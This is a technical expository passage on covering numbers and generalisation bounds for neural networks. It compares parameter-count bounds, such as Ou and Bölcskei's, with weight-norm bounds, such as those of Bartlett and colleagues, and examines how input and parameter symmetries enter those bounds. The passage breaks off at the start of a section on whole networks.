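# Covering numbers of neural networks: bounds from parameter counts and weight norms, and why they do not register symmetry

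## What a covering number is and how it bounds generalisation error

A covering number measures the size of an infinite set by the smallest number of balls of a chosen radius that together contain it. *Entropy Methods in Statistics* (van der Vaart, 2009) traces the idea to Kolmogorov and Dudley, from the 1960s on. In machine learning the set usually consists of functions, such as all those a neural network architecture can compute as its weights vary. The covering number then bounds how far the network's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data.

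The usual way to bound the covering number of a network class is to count the weights or measure their size. Sannai, Imaizumi and Kawano (2019), in *Improved Generalization Bounds of Group Invariant / Equivariant Deep Networks*, objected that such quantities "have little to do with invariance" and so cannot give tight bounds for networks with built-in symmetry, such as a network whose output does not depend on the order of its input points. How far the objection holds depends on the class of network and on where in the bound the symmetry enters.

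### Loss and the generalisation gap

A network with fixed weights is a function $f$ from inputs to predictions. Let the weights range over all permitted values and the result is a function class $F$. A loss function scores each prediction against the correct answer. The expected loss $R(f)$ is the average score over the distribution that produces the data, which nobody can compute because the distribution is unknown. The training loss $R_m(f)$ is the average over $m$ examples drawn independently from it. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap, and the theory bounds its largest value over the class,

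$$\sup_{f\in F}|R(f)-R_m(f)|.$$

The book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the bound considers the worst function in the class because learning picks the function after seeing the sample. For a function fixed in advance, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. A function chosen for its low training loss may have that low loss by chance, and a bound over the whole class holds for whichever function is chosen. If the training and expected losses differ by at most $t$ for every function in the class, then the function with the lowest training loss also has an expected loss within $2t$ of the best in the class.

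### Covers of points and covers of functions

An ε-cover of a set is a finite list of centres such that every member of the set lies within distance ε of one of them. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the length of the shortest such list, and its logarithm is the metric entropy.

When ε = 0.1, each centre covers an interval of length 0.2, so the five points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the interval from 0 to 1, and four points would be too few. If distance in the unit square is the larger of the two coordinate differences, the 25 grid points whose coordinates are both among those five values cover the square. In $n$ dimensions the count is $5^n$. Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves the general version: $\lceil B/\varepsilon\rceil^q$ points cover the cube $[-B,B]^q$. Halving ε roughly multiplies the count by $2^q$, but adds only about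 $q\log 2$ to the entropy.

Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, interpret entropy as a storage cost. In base 2, $\log N(\varepsilon)$ is the number of bits it takes to name a centre, and therefore to describe any member of the set to accuracy ε. Five bits are enough for the square above. (They attach the name "metric entropy" to the inverse quantity, the best accuracy that a given number of bits can buy.)

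Covering a set of functions requires a distance between functions. The uniform norm measures this distance as the largest difference between their outputs over all inputs. Consider the lines $f_a(x)=ax$ on $[0,1]$, with slopes between −1 and 1. Two of them differ most at $x=1$, by the difference of their slopes, so a cover of the slopes is also a cover of the lines, and ten lines suffice at ε = 0.1. The theorem for networks with bounded weights also turns a cover of the parameters into a cover of the functions, with a correction for how much a change in the weights can change the output.

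Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, require the centres to belong to the set, while Petersen and Zech's definition lets them lie outside it. Moving an outside centre inside at most doubles the radius, so the choice matters little. A packing is a set of functions that are pairwise far apart, and a large packing shows that no small cover exists. Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, proves that $N(\varepsilon)$ lies between the sizes of the largest packings at separations 2ε and ε.

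The uniform norm compares two functions at every input. A weaker distance uses only the training inputs, for instance by taking the root-mean-square difference there. This sample distance never exceeds the uniform distance, so its covering numbers are never larger, and they can be much smaller. Step functions that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold are an example. Any two with different thresholds differ by 1 somewhere between those thresholds, so no finite list covers them all in the uniform norm at ε below ½. On $m$ training inputs, the steps produce at most $m+1$ different patterns, so $m+1$ functions are enough to cover them at any ε.

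### From a finite cover to a bound on the gap

Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that changing a prediction by ε changes the loss by at most ε. The argument starts with a single function $f$, chosen before the data arrive. Its training loss is a mean of $m$ independent terms, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such a mean strays from its expectation:

$$P\big(|R(f)-R_m(f)|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

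Next take all $N=N(\varepsilon)$ centres of a cover. The chance that at least one of them strays by $t$ is no more than the sum of the separate chances, $2Ne^{-2mt^2}$. This is the union bound, and it holds however the $N$ events depend on one another. The lecture notes *Generalization* set this sum equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for $t$, which gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\log N+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

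That settles the centres. Any other function $f$ in the class lies within ε of some centre, so its expected loss differs from the centre's by at most ε, and so does its training loss. Its gap is therefore at most 2ε larger than the centre's. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{f\in F}|R(f)-R_m(f)|\le 2\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\log N(\varepsilon)+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

A smaller ε shrinks the first term and inflates the second, and one picks the ε that balances them.

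The covering number enters only through its logarithm because each centre's chance of failure falls exponentially in $m$. A modest increase in the sample pays for a huge increase in the number of centres. With $m=10{,}000$ and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.016 for one function, 0.031 for a million functions and 0.041 for a million million. Read the other way round, the square-root term stays below $t$ once

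$$m\ge\frac{\log N(\varepsilon)+\log(2/\delta)}{2t^2},$$

so the sample requirement is linear in the entropy. Cucker and Smale (2001), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Learning*, derive the same linear dependence for squared loss.

They also point out that the last step of the proof needs the uniform norm. Two functions that agree on average over the data distribution may still disagree at the points in the sample. This proof also can't use the sample distance instead, because the centres would then depend on the data, and Hoeffding's inequality applies only to functions chosen before the sample is drawn.

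### Rademacher complexity and Dudley's integral

Rademacher complexity gets round that obstacle. Attach to each training input $x_i$ a random sign $\sigma_i$, plus or minus one with equal probability, and ask how well the best function in the class matches the signs:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(F)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\,\sup_{f\in F}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i f(x_i).$$

The Rademacher complexity of a single function is zero, and that of a class with values in $[-1,1]$ that can reproduce every sign pattern on the sample is 1. *Generalization* states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, expected loss exceeds training loss by at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses plus $3\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2m}$. Rademacher complexity depends only on the functions' values on the sample, so a cover in the sample distance is enough to bound it. Kakade, in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, shows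 that one such cover gives $\mathrm{Rad}(F)\le\varepsilon+\sqrt{2\log N(\varepsilon)/m}$ for predictions in $[-1,1]$.

Dudley's integral replaces the single cover by covers at every scale:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(F)\le\inf_{\alpha\ge0}\left(4\alpha+12\int_\alpha^\infty\sqrt{\frac{\log N(\varepsilon)}{m}}\,d\varepsilon\right).$$

The proof approximates a function by a coarse centre, corrects that to a centre at half the radius, and so on. Fine scales involve many possible corrections, but each correction is small, so a scale ε contributes only about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon)/m}$. The one-cover bound multiplies the square root of the entropy at the finest scale by 1, the size of the functions, instead of by ε. The improvement can be only a logarithmic factor or a change of exponent. For a class of dimension $k$, as Kakade works out, the bound improves from order $\sqrt{k\log m/m}$ to $\sqrt{k/m}$,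 and for non-decreasing functions it improves from $(\log m/m)^{1/3}$ to $\sqrt{\log m/m}$. *Random Process and Metric Entropy* (Chen and Wang, 2022) presents a partial converse, Sudakov's inequality, which uses entropy to bound from below the expected maximum of a family of Gaussian variables, a quantity closely related to the random-sign average above.

The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is a combinatorial measure of a class of yes/no functions, defined as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Indicators of intervals on the line have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and misses the middle one. Half-spaces in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d+1$, which equals their number of parameters, but the two numbers can differ. Petersen and Zech give the standard counterexample, in which the functions that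 record whether $\sin(wx)$ is non-negative have one parameter $w$ and infinite VC dimension. The pseudodimension extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions by giving each input its own threshold and recording whether the function's value lies above or below it. Rebeschini notes in *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining* that the elementary VC bound on Rademacher complexity has a logarithmic factor in $m$, which covering arguments remove.

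### Three growth laws

How fast the entropy grows as ε shrinks decides how fast the gap closes as $m$ grows. Three laws recur.

A class with $S$ bounded parameters has entropy of order $S\log(1/\varepsilon)$ because, as with the cube, a grid in $S$ dimensions has about $(1/\varepsilon)^S$ points. For a ball of radius $R$ in any $S$-dimensional normed space, Cucker and Smale prove the bound $S\log(4R/\varepsilon)$. A parameter count alone gives no guarantee if the parameters are unbounded, since Mao and Xu exhibit a family with three unrestricted parameters that comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function on $[0,1]$. Even with bounded weights, an error bound of order $\sqrt{S/m}$ for $m$ training examples exceeds 1 and is vacuous when there are many more parameters than examples. Petersen and Zech collect well-known image classifiers from the ImageNet competition, all of which have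 more parameters than the 1.2 million training images, the largest about a thousand times more. These networks evidently work anyway, which is consistent with the bound because it is only an upper bound on the error.

The entropy of a norm-bounded class instead scales as $A^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $A$ measures the size of the weights and inputs. *Generalization* proves that linear functions $w\cdot x$, with weight vectors of length at most $B$ and inputs of length at most $R$, have Rademacher complexity at most $BR/\sqrt m$ in any dimension. Applying Sudakov's inequality to the Gaussian version of that estimate gives an entropy bound of order $(BR)^2/\varepsilon^2$ in the sample distance, which does not depend on the number of weights. Avoiding that dependence takes more care for deep networks. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017),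 remark that an older proof covers the weight matrices explicitly and so includes the parameter count as a factor. Their norm theorem avoids this factor by covering each layer's outputs on the sample.

The third law covers all functions of $n$ inputs whose Lipschitz constant is below a fixed limit, whether or not a network computes them. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. To bound the entropy, we cut the input cube into cells of side about ε. Each function changes little within a cell, so one rounded value per cell is enough to describe it, and given the value in one cell, only a few values are possible in a neighbouring cell. The number of descriptions is therefore a constant raised to the number of cells, and the entropy is proportional to the number of cells, $V/\varepsilon^n$, with $V$ proportional to the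 volume of the input region. The entropy grows more slowly as ε shrinks if the functions are smoother. For functions with $s$ derivatives (in the Sobolev sense, with $s>n/2$), Cucker and Smale give the exponent $n/s$ in place of $n$.

Putting each law into the one-cover bound and into Dudley's integral gives these orders of magnitude, without constants and, in the last row, for $n\ge3$:

| Metric entropy | Gap from one cover | Gap from Dudley's integral | Examples for a gap of $t$ |
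|---|---|---|---|
| $S\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\sqrt{S\log m/m}$ | $\sqrt{S/m}$ | $S/t^2$ |
| $A^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sqrt{A}\,m^{-1/4}$ | $A\log m/\sqrt m$ | $A^2/t^2$, up to logarithms |
| $V/\varepsilon^n$ | $(V/m)^{1/(n+2)}$ | $(V/m)^{1/n}$ | $V/t^n$ |

Halving the gap requires about four times the data under the first two laws and $2^n$ times the data under the third. $2^n$ is 1,024 with ten inputs and about $10^{30}$ with a hundred.

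### Symmetry of inputs and symmetry of weights

A group $G$ is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo without leaving the set, and its order $|G|$ is the number of transformations in it. For example, the swap $(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(x_2,x_1)$ and the transformation that does nothing form a group of order 2, because swapping twice restores the original inputs.

The orbit of an input is the set of all its transformed copies. If the transformation swaps the two coordinates, the orbit of (0.2, 0.7) contains that point and (0.7, 0.2), while the orbit of (0.4, 0.4) contains only that point. The quotient space has one point for each orbit. For the unit square under the swap, it is the triangle where $x_1\ge x_2$, which contains exactly one point from each orbit.

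A function is invariant if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, $f(g\cdot x)=f(x)$ for every $g$ in $G$, and equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way, $f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$. The sum $x_1+x_2$ is invariant under swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$. The map $(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(x_1^2,x_2^2)$ is equivariant, because swapping the inputs swaps the outputs. The difference $x_1-x_2$ is not invariant, because the swap flips its sign.

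All of this concerns input symmetry. Networks have another kind of symmetry, in their weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines it as a group acting on the weights θ such that $f(g\cdot\theta,x)=f(\theta,x)$ for all weights and all inputs. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and $d$ is the number of hidden neurons. The order of the terms does not affect the sum, so relabelling the neurons, each with its own $w_j$, $b_j$ and $a_j$, changes nothing. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out this symmetry alongside a continuous one. If σ is the ReLU function, $\max(0,z)$, one can multiply $w_j$ and $b_j$ by any positive number and divide $a_j$ by it. The rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh activations,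 as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, but the relabelling works for every σ and gives up to $d!$ weight settings for one function.

Input symmetry and parameter symmetry are easy to confuse because both may involve permutations. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ has two hidden neurons, and swapping them leaves the function unchanged. Swapping the inputs changes the function, because the output is 1 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 1). Only some functions have input symmetry, so imposing it removes functions from the class. Parameter symmetry holds for every setting of the weights, so it removes no functions. Its only effect is that a cover built by listing weight settings lists the same functions many times.

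### Dividing the covering number, or dividing its logarithm

If a symmetry means that a cover needs only one in every $k$ of its centres, the covering number falls from $N$ to $N/k$ and the entropy falls from $\log N$ to $\log N-\log k$. If a symmetry instead divides the entropy by $k$, the covering number falls to $N^{1/k}$ and the sample requirement falls by a factor of $k$, apart from the small confidence term $\log(2/\delta)$.

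Dividing the entropy can reduce the number of examples required far more than dividing the covering number does. With an entropy of 10,000, a target of $t=0.05$ for the square-root term, and δ = 0.01, the bound requires about 2,001,000 examples. Dividing the covering number by $10!$, or 3,628,800, subtracts 15.1 from the entropy and reduces the requirement to about 1,998,000. Dividing the entropy by 2 reduces the requirement to about 1,001,000.

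Relabelling hidden neurons belongs to the first case, since accounting for it shortens the list of centres by a factor of at most $d!$. Swapping two inputs can belong to the second. A Lipschitz function on the square that is invariant under the swap is determined by its values on the triangle, which has half the area, so $V$ halves in $V/\varepsilon^2$ and so does the entropy. Sannai and colleagues use this effect in their quotient-space bounds. A bound of the form $S\log(1/\varepsilon)$ does not depend on the volume of the input space, so the swap can lower the leading term only by lowering $S$, as happens when an architecture enforces the symmetry by using one weight in several places.

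## Fully connected networks with bounded weights

In a fully connected network, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before it. If no weight can exceed a fixed size, the possible weight settings fill a cube, which a finite grid can cover. The required grid spacing depends on how much a small error in a weight can grow by the time it reaches the output.

Let $L$ be the number of layers of weights, so a network with four hidden layers has $L=5$. Let $W$ be the size of the largest layer, counting the input as a layer. Every weight and bias lies between $-B$ and $B$, with $B\ge1$, and every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The network has ReLU activations and one output.

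### How a change in the weights reaches the output

Take two networks of the same shape, $f$ and $\tilde f$, and suppose that no weight or bias of one differs from its counterpart in the other by more than η. Then at every input

$$|f(x)-\tilde f(x)|\le L(W+1)^LB^{L-1}\,\eta.$$

Ou and Bölcskei use this inequality to construct their cover. The proof in *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning in Besov and mixed smooth* (2018) replaces the layers of $f$ with those of $\tilde f$ one at a time and adds up the changes in the output.

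The network's inputs have size at most 1. Each neuron sums at most $W$ signals, with weights of at most $B$, and adds a bias of at most $B$. One layer can therefore enlarge the largest signal by a factor of at most $B(W+1)$, so signals reach layer $k$ with size at most $(B(W+1))^{k-1}$. Swapping layer $k$ changes each of its weights and biases by $\eta$, which shifts each of its sums by at most $\eta(W+1)^kB^{k-1}$. Each of the $L-k$ later layers can stretch that shift by a factor of at most $WB$, because ReLU never widens the difference between two numbers. Swapping any one layer therefore moves the output by at most $\eta(W+1)^LB^{L-1}$, and swapping all $L$ layers one at a time moves it by at most $L$ times that amount.

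Some networks come close to this limit. One example has $W$ units in every layer except the output, zero biases, and all weights equal to the same positive number $w$. When every input is 1, the output is $W^Lw^L$, and near $w=B$ it changes with $w$ at the rate $LW^LB^{L-1}$. For $W=100$ and $L=5$, this rate is within about 5% of the lemma's factor. A network with weights of mixed signs is usually far less sensitive, because the contributions partly cancel.

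### Rounding every weight to a grid

To build an ε-cover, round each weight towards zero to a multiple of $2^{-b}$. No weight moves by more than $2^{-b}$, so the output moves by at most ε if

$$b=\left\lceil\log_2\frac{L(W+1)^LB^{L-1}}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil.$$

Between $-B$ and $B$ there are at most $2^{b+1}B+1$ multiples of $2^{-b}$. A network with $S$ parameters has that many options for each of them, and the networks with rounded weights form the cover. In bits, its entropy is

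$$\log_2N(\varepsilon)\le S\log_2(2^{b+1}B+1),$$

which is $S$ times the logarithm of a constant multiple of $L(W+1)^LB^L/\varepsilon$. This is the parameter-count bound.

For example, a network with 10 inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 31,501 weights and biases: 1,100 in the first layer, 10,100 in each of the next three and 101 in the last. With $B=1$ and ε = 0.01, the lemma's factor divided by ε is about $5.3\times10^{12}$, so $b=43$ and each parameter takes 44 bits. The whole network takes about 1.4 million bits.

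The formula for the gap uses natural logarithms, so the number of bits is multiplied by 0.693 to give an entropy of about 961,000. The square-root term falls to 0.1 at about 48 million examples, some 1,500 per parameter. The rounding error adds $2\varepsilon=0.02$, so the guaranteed gap is 0.12. Reducing the total to 0.1 at the same ε would take 75 million examples.

About 33 of the 44 bits come from the factor $(W+1)^L$, which accounts for the growth of errors through five layers, and fewer than 7 come from the accuracy of 0.01. Dudley's integral would therefore help little here. It can remove the contribution of a fine ε, but the 33 bits remain under the square root, and the integral introduces a constant of 12.

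### Where the method comes from

The standard reference is Anthony and Bartlett (1999), *The Dimensions of Neural Networks*, a chapter from a textbook on neural network learning. They consider fully connected networks with small weights and activations that are bounded and Lipschitz, such as the sigmoid. They use covering numbers to bound the fat-shattering dimension, a relative of the pseudodimension that requires functions to clear each threshold by a margin. One of their two main results is in terms of the number of parameters. The other depends on the size of the weights but, "somewhat surprisingly" in their words, not on how many there are.

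ReLU is unbounded, so these assumptions exclude it. With a bounded activation, the signals can't grow from layer to layer, and the argument above becomes simpler. The bound hardly improves, though, because each later layer can still multiply an error from an early layer by up to $WB$.

Statisticians took up the method for ReLU networks in order to study regression, the problem of recovering an unknown function from noisy values. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved a covering bound for networks with weights of at most 1 and at most $s$ non-zero parameters, and cites Anthony and Bartlett's Theorem 14.5 as a related result. His bound on the entropy is

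$$(s+1)\log\frac{2LV^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $V$ is the product over all layers, input and output included, of the layer's size plus one. ($L$ is again the number of weight layers; he counts hidden layers.) Using the actual sizes instead of the largest one makes a small difference. In the example it would save about two bits per parameter.

Schmidt-Hieber then uses the entropy to bound the expected squared error of the fitted network by a constant times the sum of three terms: the squared error of the best network in the class, the entropy divided by the number of examples, and the radius of the cover. He adds a further term if training stops short of the best fit. The entropy appears here without the square root. A larger network approximates the unknown function better but has more entropy, so he chooses the size that balances approximation error against entropy.

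### A matching lower bound

A cover built by rounding might be wasteful, since a cleverer choice of centres could need far fewer. Ou and Bölcskei proved that for large networks it can't reduce the entropy by more than a constant factor. Their theorem concerns all ReLU networks with width at most $W$, depth at most $L$ and weights at most $B$. For ε below ½,

$$c\,W^2L\log_2\frac{(W+1)^LB^L}{\varepsilon}\;\le\;\log_2N(\varepsilon)\;\le\;C\,W^2L\log_2\frac{(W+1)^LB^L}{\varepsilon}.$$

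The upper bound holds with $C=30$ and follows from the grid and a count of all the architectures within the limits. They acknowledge that this proof contains no new idea. The lower bound requires $W$ and $L$ to be at least 60.

The proof uses a large packing at separation 2ε, made of functions of a single input, since a network with more inputs can ignore the rest. To construct these functions, the proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $n$ equal pieces, chooses a height at each division point and joins the heights by straight lines. If each height has $k$ possible values, there are about $k^n$ such functions. The distance between two functions is their average difference. Changing one height affects only about $1/n$ of the interval, so the permitted heights have to be about $\varepsilon n$ apart. If heights can go up to $E$, each has about $E/(\varepsilon n)$ possible values, and the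 entropy is at least of order $n\log(E/(\varepsilon n))$.

It remains to show that the networks can produce such functions with large $n$ and large $E$. Ou and Bölcskei use a construction from their earlier work, in which a network of width $20u$ and depth $30v$, with weights of at most 1, computes every such function with about $u^2v$ division points. So $n$ is proportional to $W^2L$, which is the order of the number of weights. This construction allows only very small heights, so the proof uses it for half the depth and uses the other $30v$ layers to amplify the signal. Each of these layers can multiply the signal by about $B$ times half the layer's width, so $E$ grows exponentially with depth. Multiplying $n$ by the logarithm of $E/(\varepsilon n)$ gives the lower bound in the theorem.

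The amplifier explains why $(W+1)^LB^L$ belongs in the formula and is not just an artifact of a pessimistic lemma about rounding errors in the upper bound. The class contains functions whose values are exponentially large in the depth, and an ε-cover has to distinguish them. For deep networks this makes the entropy grow with the square of the depth, because an extra layer adds parameters and also increases the number of bits needed to describe every other parameter.

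The theorem establishes how entropy grows with width, depth and weight size, but its constants are too loose to give useful numbers for a particular network. The proof gives $c=1/92{,}160{,}000$ for the lower bound, and with $C=30$ for the upper bound the two differ by a factor of almost three billion. For $W=L=60$, $B=1$ and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is less than one bit, although an earlier line of the same proof guarantees more than 100. Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants to keep the proof readable and say that improvements are possible. For the example network with 31,501 parameters, the upper bound is about 60 million bits, 43 times the direct count. The lower bound doesn't apply to this network because five layers of weights are too few.

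### What the entropy limits

If every function in a class lies within $\kappa$ of a network, then a cover of the networks also covers that class at a somewhat larger radius. The networks must therefore have at least about as much entropy as the class. The 1-Lipschitz functions on $[0,1]$ have entropy of order $1/\kappa$, and networks with $B=1$ have entropy of order $W^2L^2\log W$ when the depth term dominates. So the worst approximation error can't fall below order $1/(W^2L^2\log W)$. Ou and Bölcskei match this limit with an explicit construction.

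They also apply the result to regression. For Lipschitz functions of one variable and $n$ noisy examples, they fix the width and let the depth $L$ grow like $n^{1/6}$. The squared approximation error is of order $L^{-4}=n^{-2/3}$, and the entropy divided by $n$ is of order $L^2/n=n^{-2/3}$. No estimator has a better rate, and the best earlier result for such networks had an extra factor of $(\log n)^6$. A bound based on parameter count is therefore sharp enough to give the optimal rate for this problem.

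Recent papers still use this comparison. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) compares a covering bound from Nakada and Imaizumi with a packing of the target functions, which are defined by a condition on their Fourier transforms. Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei (2026), in *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions*, apply the argument to networks that feed their own state back in at every step. If the size and weights of these networks are bounded, the set of functions they can compute in $t$ steps has limited entropy, so higher accuracy requires more steps.

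### Sparse, quantised and unbounded weights

A sparse network has at most $s$ non-zero weights, but training may choose which ones, so a cover has to list their positions as well as their values. In the example, a position among 31,501 takes about 15 bits, so networks with at most 1,000 non-zero parameters need at most 59 bits per non-zero parameter for position and value together, or 59,000 in all. The number of examples needed for a square-root term of 0.1 falls from 48 million to about 2 million. *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning in Besov and mixed smooth* uses more bits for each position, $L\log_2(W+1)$, which doubles the exponent of $W+1$ in the formula.

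Ou and Bölcskei prove that the entropy of sparse networks is at most of order

$$\min\{s,W^2L\}\,\log\frac{(W+1)^LB^L}{\varepsilon}.$$

Their lower bound has the same form, except that it replaces $W$ inside the logarithm with about $\sqrt{s/L}$ when that is smaller, so the upper and lower bounds can differ by a logarithmic factor. Sparsity reduces the number of parameters counted in the bounds, but each one contributes about as much as before.

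Quantised networks draw their weights from a fixed finite list, as any network stored on a computer does. For weights with about $a$ binary digits before the point and $b$ after it, Ou and Bölcskei find entropy of order

$$W^2L\,\min\left\{a+b,\ \log_2\frac{(W+1)^L2^{aL}}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

When ε is large, quantised networks are as hard to cover as networks with real weights. As ε shrinks, their entropy eventually stops growing, because the class is finite and can serve as its own cover.

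The example falls in the second regime, since the grid needs 44 bits per parameter and computers commonly store weights in 32 or fewer. Counting the networks that a computer can store then gives a better bound than covering the real-valued ones, and the rounding term $2\varepsilon$ disappears. The bound requires about 35 million examples at 32 bits and 8.7 million at 8 bits. It would still require 1.1 million if each parameter had only two possible values, so the requirement is large mainly because the network has 31,501 parameters.

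Ou and Bölcskei show that for networks with weights from a finite list to approximate every bounded-weight network of the same size to accuracy κ, each weight needs at least a constant times $\log_2((W+1)^LB^L/\kappa)$ bits. An evenly spaced grid achieves that order, so a better choice of weight values could reduce the number of bits by at most a constant factor.

Without any limit on the weights, the uniform covering number is infinite, because even the functions $wx$ can be arbitrarily far apart. A weaker result holds if the output is clipped to the range from −1 to 1. Ou and Bölcskei bound the entropy of clipped networks in root-mean-square distance, under any distribution of inputs, by a constant times $W^2L^2\log(WL)\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This bound does not depend on the weight bound $B$, and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ now multiplies the depth term instead of being added to it.

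### Trained networks

48 million examples are enough for every setting of the 31,501 parameters at once, but this is an upper bound on the number needed, so it gives no reason to expect a network trained on fewer to fail. The lower bound of Ou and Bölcskei gives no such reason either. It rules out a much smaller cover, but a class without a small cover can still have a small gap, as the step functions with a movable threshold do.

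A trained network is a single member of the class and may be much simpler than its parameter count suggests. Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026), in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for activations with convergent Taylor series, such as the sigmoid, under conditions on the weights and the range of inputs. Given one fixed wide network, they construct a narrower one of the same depth whose output is within ε of the original's at every input. The new width is of order $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^d$ for $d$ inputs, with constants that depend on the original weights but not separately on the original width.

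Wang and colleagues compress one given network and do not claim a common width for a whole family, so their theorem yields no smaller cover of the class. It is therefore compatible with another result of Ou and Bölcskei, that a smaller architecture can't reproduce every network in a larger one, and can approximate them all only if its weights are exponentially larger. The theorem of Wang and colleagues also excludes ReLU and works best with very few inputs. The width it allows is the number of Taylor coefficients that the narrow network has to match. With 10 inputs, that is 66 for terms up to second order. For terms up to third order it is 286, which is more than the 100 neurons in each hidden layer of the example.

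Trained weights are also far from the worst case in the perturbation lemma, where every weight has the same sign and the largest permitted size. Schmidt-Hieber points out that common initial weight matrices are nearly orthogonal and that training usually leaves the weights close to their initial values. An orthogonal matrix doesn't lengthen any vector, whereas the lemma allows for growth by a factor of $B(W+1)$ in every layer. A bound based on the norms of whole weight matrices can take this difference into account. Bartlett had already shown in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* that the performance of sigmoid networks on new data can depend on the size of the weights rather than their number.

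### The quantities in the formula

Changing one feature of the example at a time shows how much each quantity matters.

| Network | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 31,501 | 44 | 1.39 million |
| ε = 0.005 instead of 0.01 | 31,501 | 45 | 1.42 million |
| 20 inputs instead of 10 | 32,501 | 44 | 1.43 million |
| $B=2$ instead of 1 | 31,501 | 49 | 1.54 million |
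| 200 neurons per hidden layer instead of 100 | 123,001 | 49 | 6.03 million |
| Nine hidden layers instead of four | 82,001 | 78 | 6.40 million |

The formula depends on the parameter count $S$ (counting a shared weight once), the width $W$, the depth $L$, the weight bound $B$ and the accuracy ε. The number of inputs affects it only through $S$ and $W$, and the range of the inputs only through a constant inside the logarithm. The formula does not correct for the duplicate centres produced by reordering the hidden neurons. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) examines this redundancy. The formula also has no term for the training data, the training method or a group acting on the inputs. Sannai and colleagues objected to the last of these omissions.

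## Networks with bounded weight norms

Parameter-count bounds give useful guarantees only when there are far more training examples than weights, yet trained networks often do well with fewer. Theorists therefore looked for a quantity that can stay small as the number of weights grows. Since the 1990s, the main candidate has been the magnitude of the weights.

Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, gave the full version of the result on sigmoid networks mentioned above. The units in his networks apply a bounded Lipschitz function such as the sigmoid, and the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most $a$. A training example counts as a success only if the output has the right sign and lies at least a fixed distance from zero. In the earlier conference version, Bartlett bounds the probability of error by the fraction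 of training examples that fail this test, plus a term of order

$$(ca)^{L(L+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{m}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, for $L$ layers, $n$ inputs, $m$ examples and a constant $c$. The number of hidden units does not appear. No argument from VC dimension could give this, because two-layer networks with unlimited hidden units have infinite VC dimension even when their weights are small. Their fat-shattering dimension is finite. The bound grows very quickly with depth, however. If $ca=2$, the factor in front of the square root is 8 for two layers and 32,768 for five.

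### Covering the outputs of one layer

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, replaced this factor with a product of one norm per layer, multiplied by a correction. The bound uses two norms. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The (2,1) norm is the sum, over all neurons in the layer, of the Euclidean length of each neuron's incoming weights. A 100-by-100 orthogonal matrix has spectral norm 1 and (2,1) norm 100.

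Their proof starts by covering the set of outputs that a single layer can produce on the training examples. The layer has $S$ weights, no biases and a (2,1) norm of at most $b$. Its inputs are fixed and have root-mean-square length $R$ over those examples.

The tool is Maurey's sparsification lemma, which Bartlett had already used in the 1990s. Suppose a vector is a weighted average of $N$ known vectors, each of length at most $r$. If we draw $k$ of these vectors at random, with the weights as probabilities, the plain average of the draws has expected squared distance at most $r^2/k$ from the original vector, so at least one outcome is that close. There are at most $N^k$ outcomes, and together they cover every weighted average to within $r/\sqrt k$.

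For a layer, the known vectors are the outputs it would produce if only one weight were non-zero, with either sign, all rescaled to the same length. That makes $2S$ of them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a common length of $Rb$ is enough to write any permitted output of the layer as a weighted average. Setting $k=\lceil R^2b^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ gives

$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le\left\lceil\frac{R^2b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\log(2S).$$

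The number of draws depends on the norms and the accuracy. The number of weights determines only how many options each draw has, so it appears inside the logarithm. With 100 inputs, 100 neurons, $R=1$, $b=10$ and ε = 0.5, the entropy is at most 3,961. Doubling the numbers of inputs and neurons quadruples the number of weights but raises the bound by 14%, provided $b$ stays the same.

### From one layer to a network

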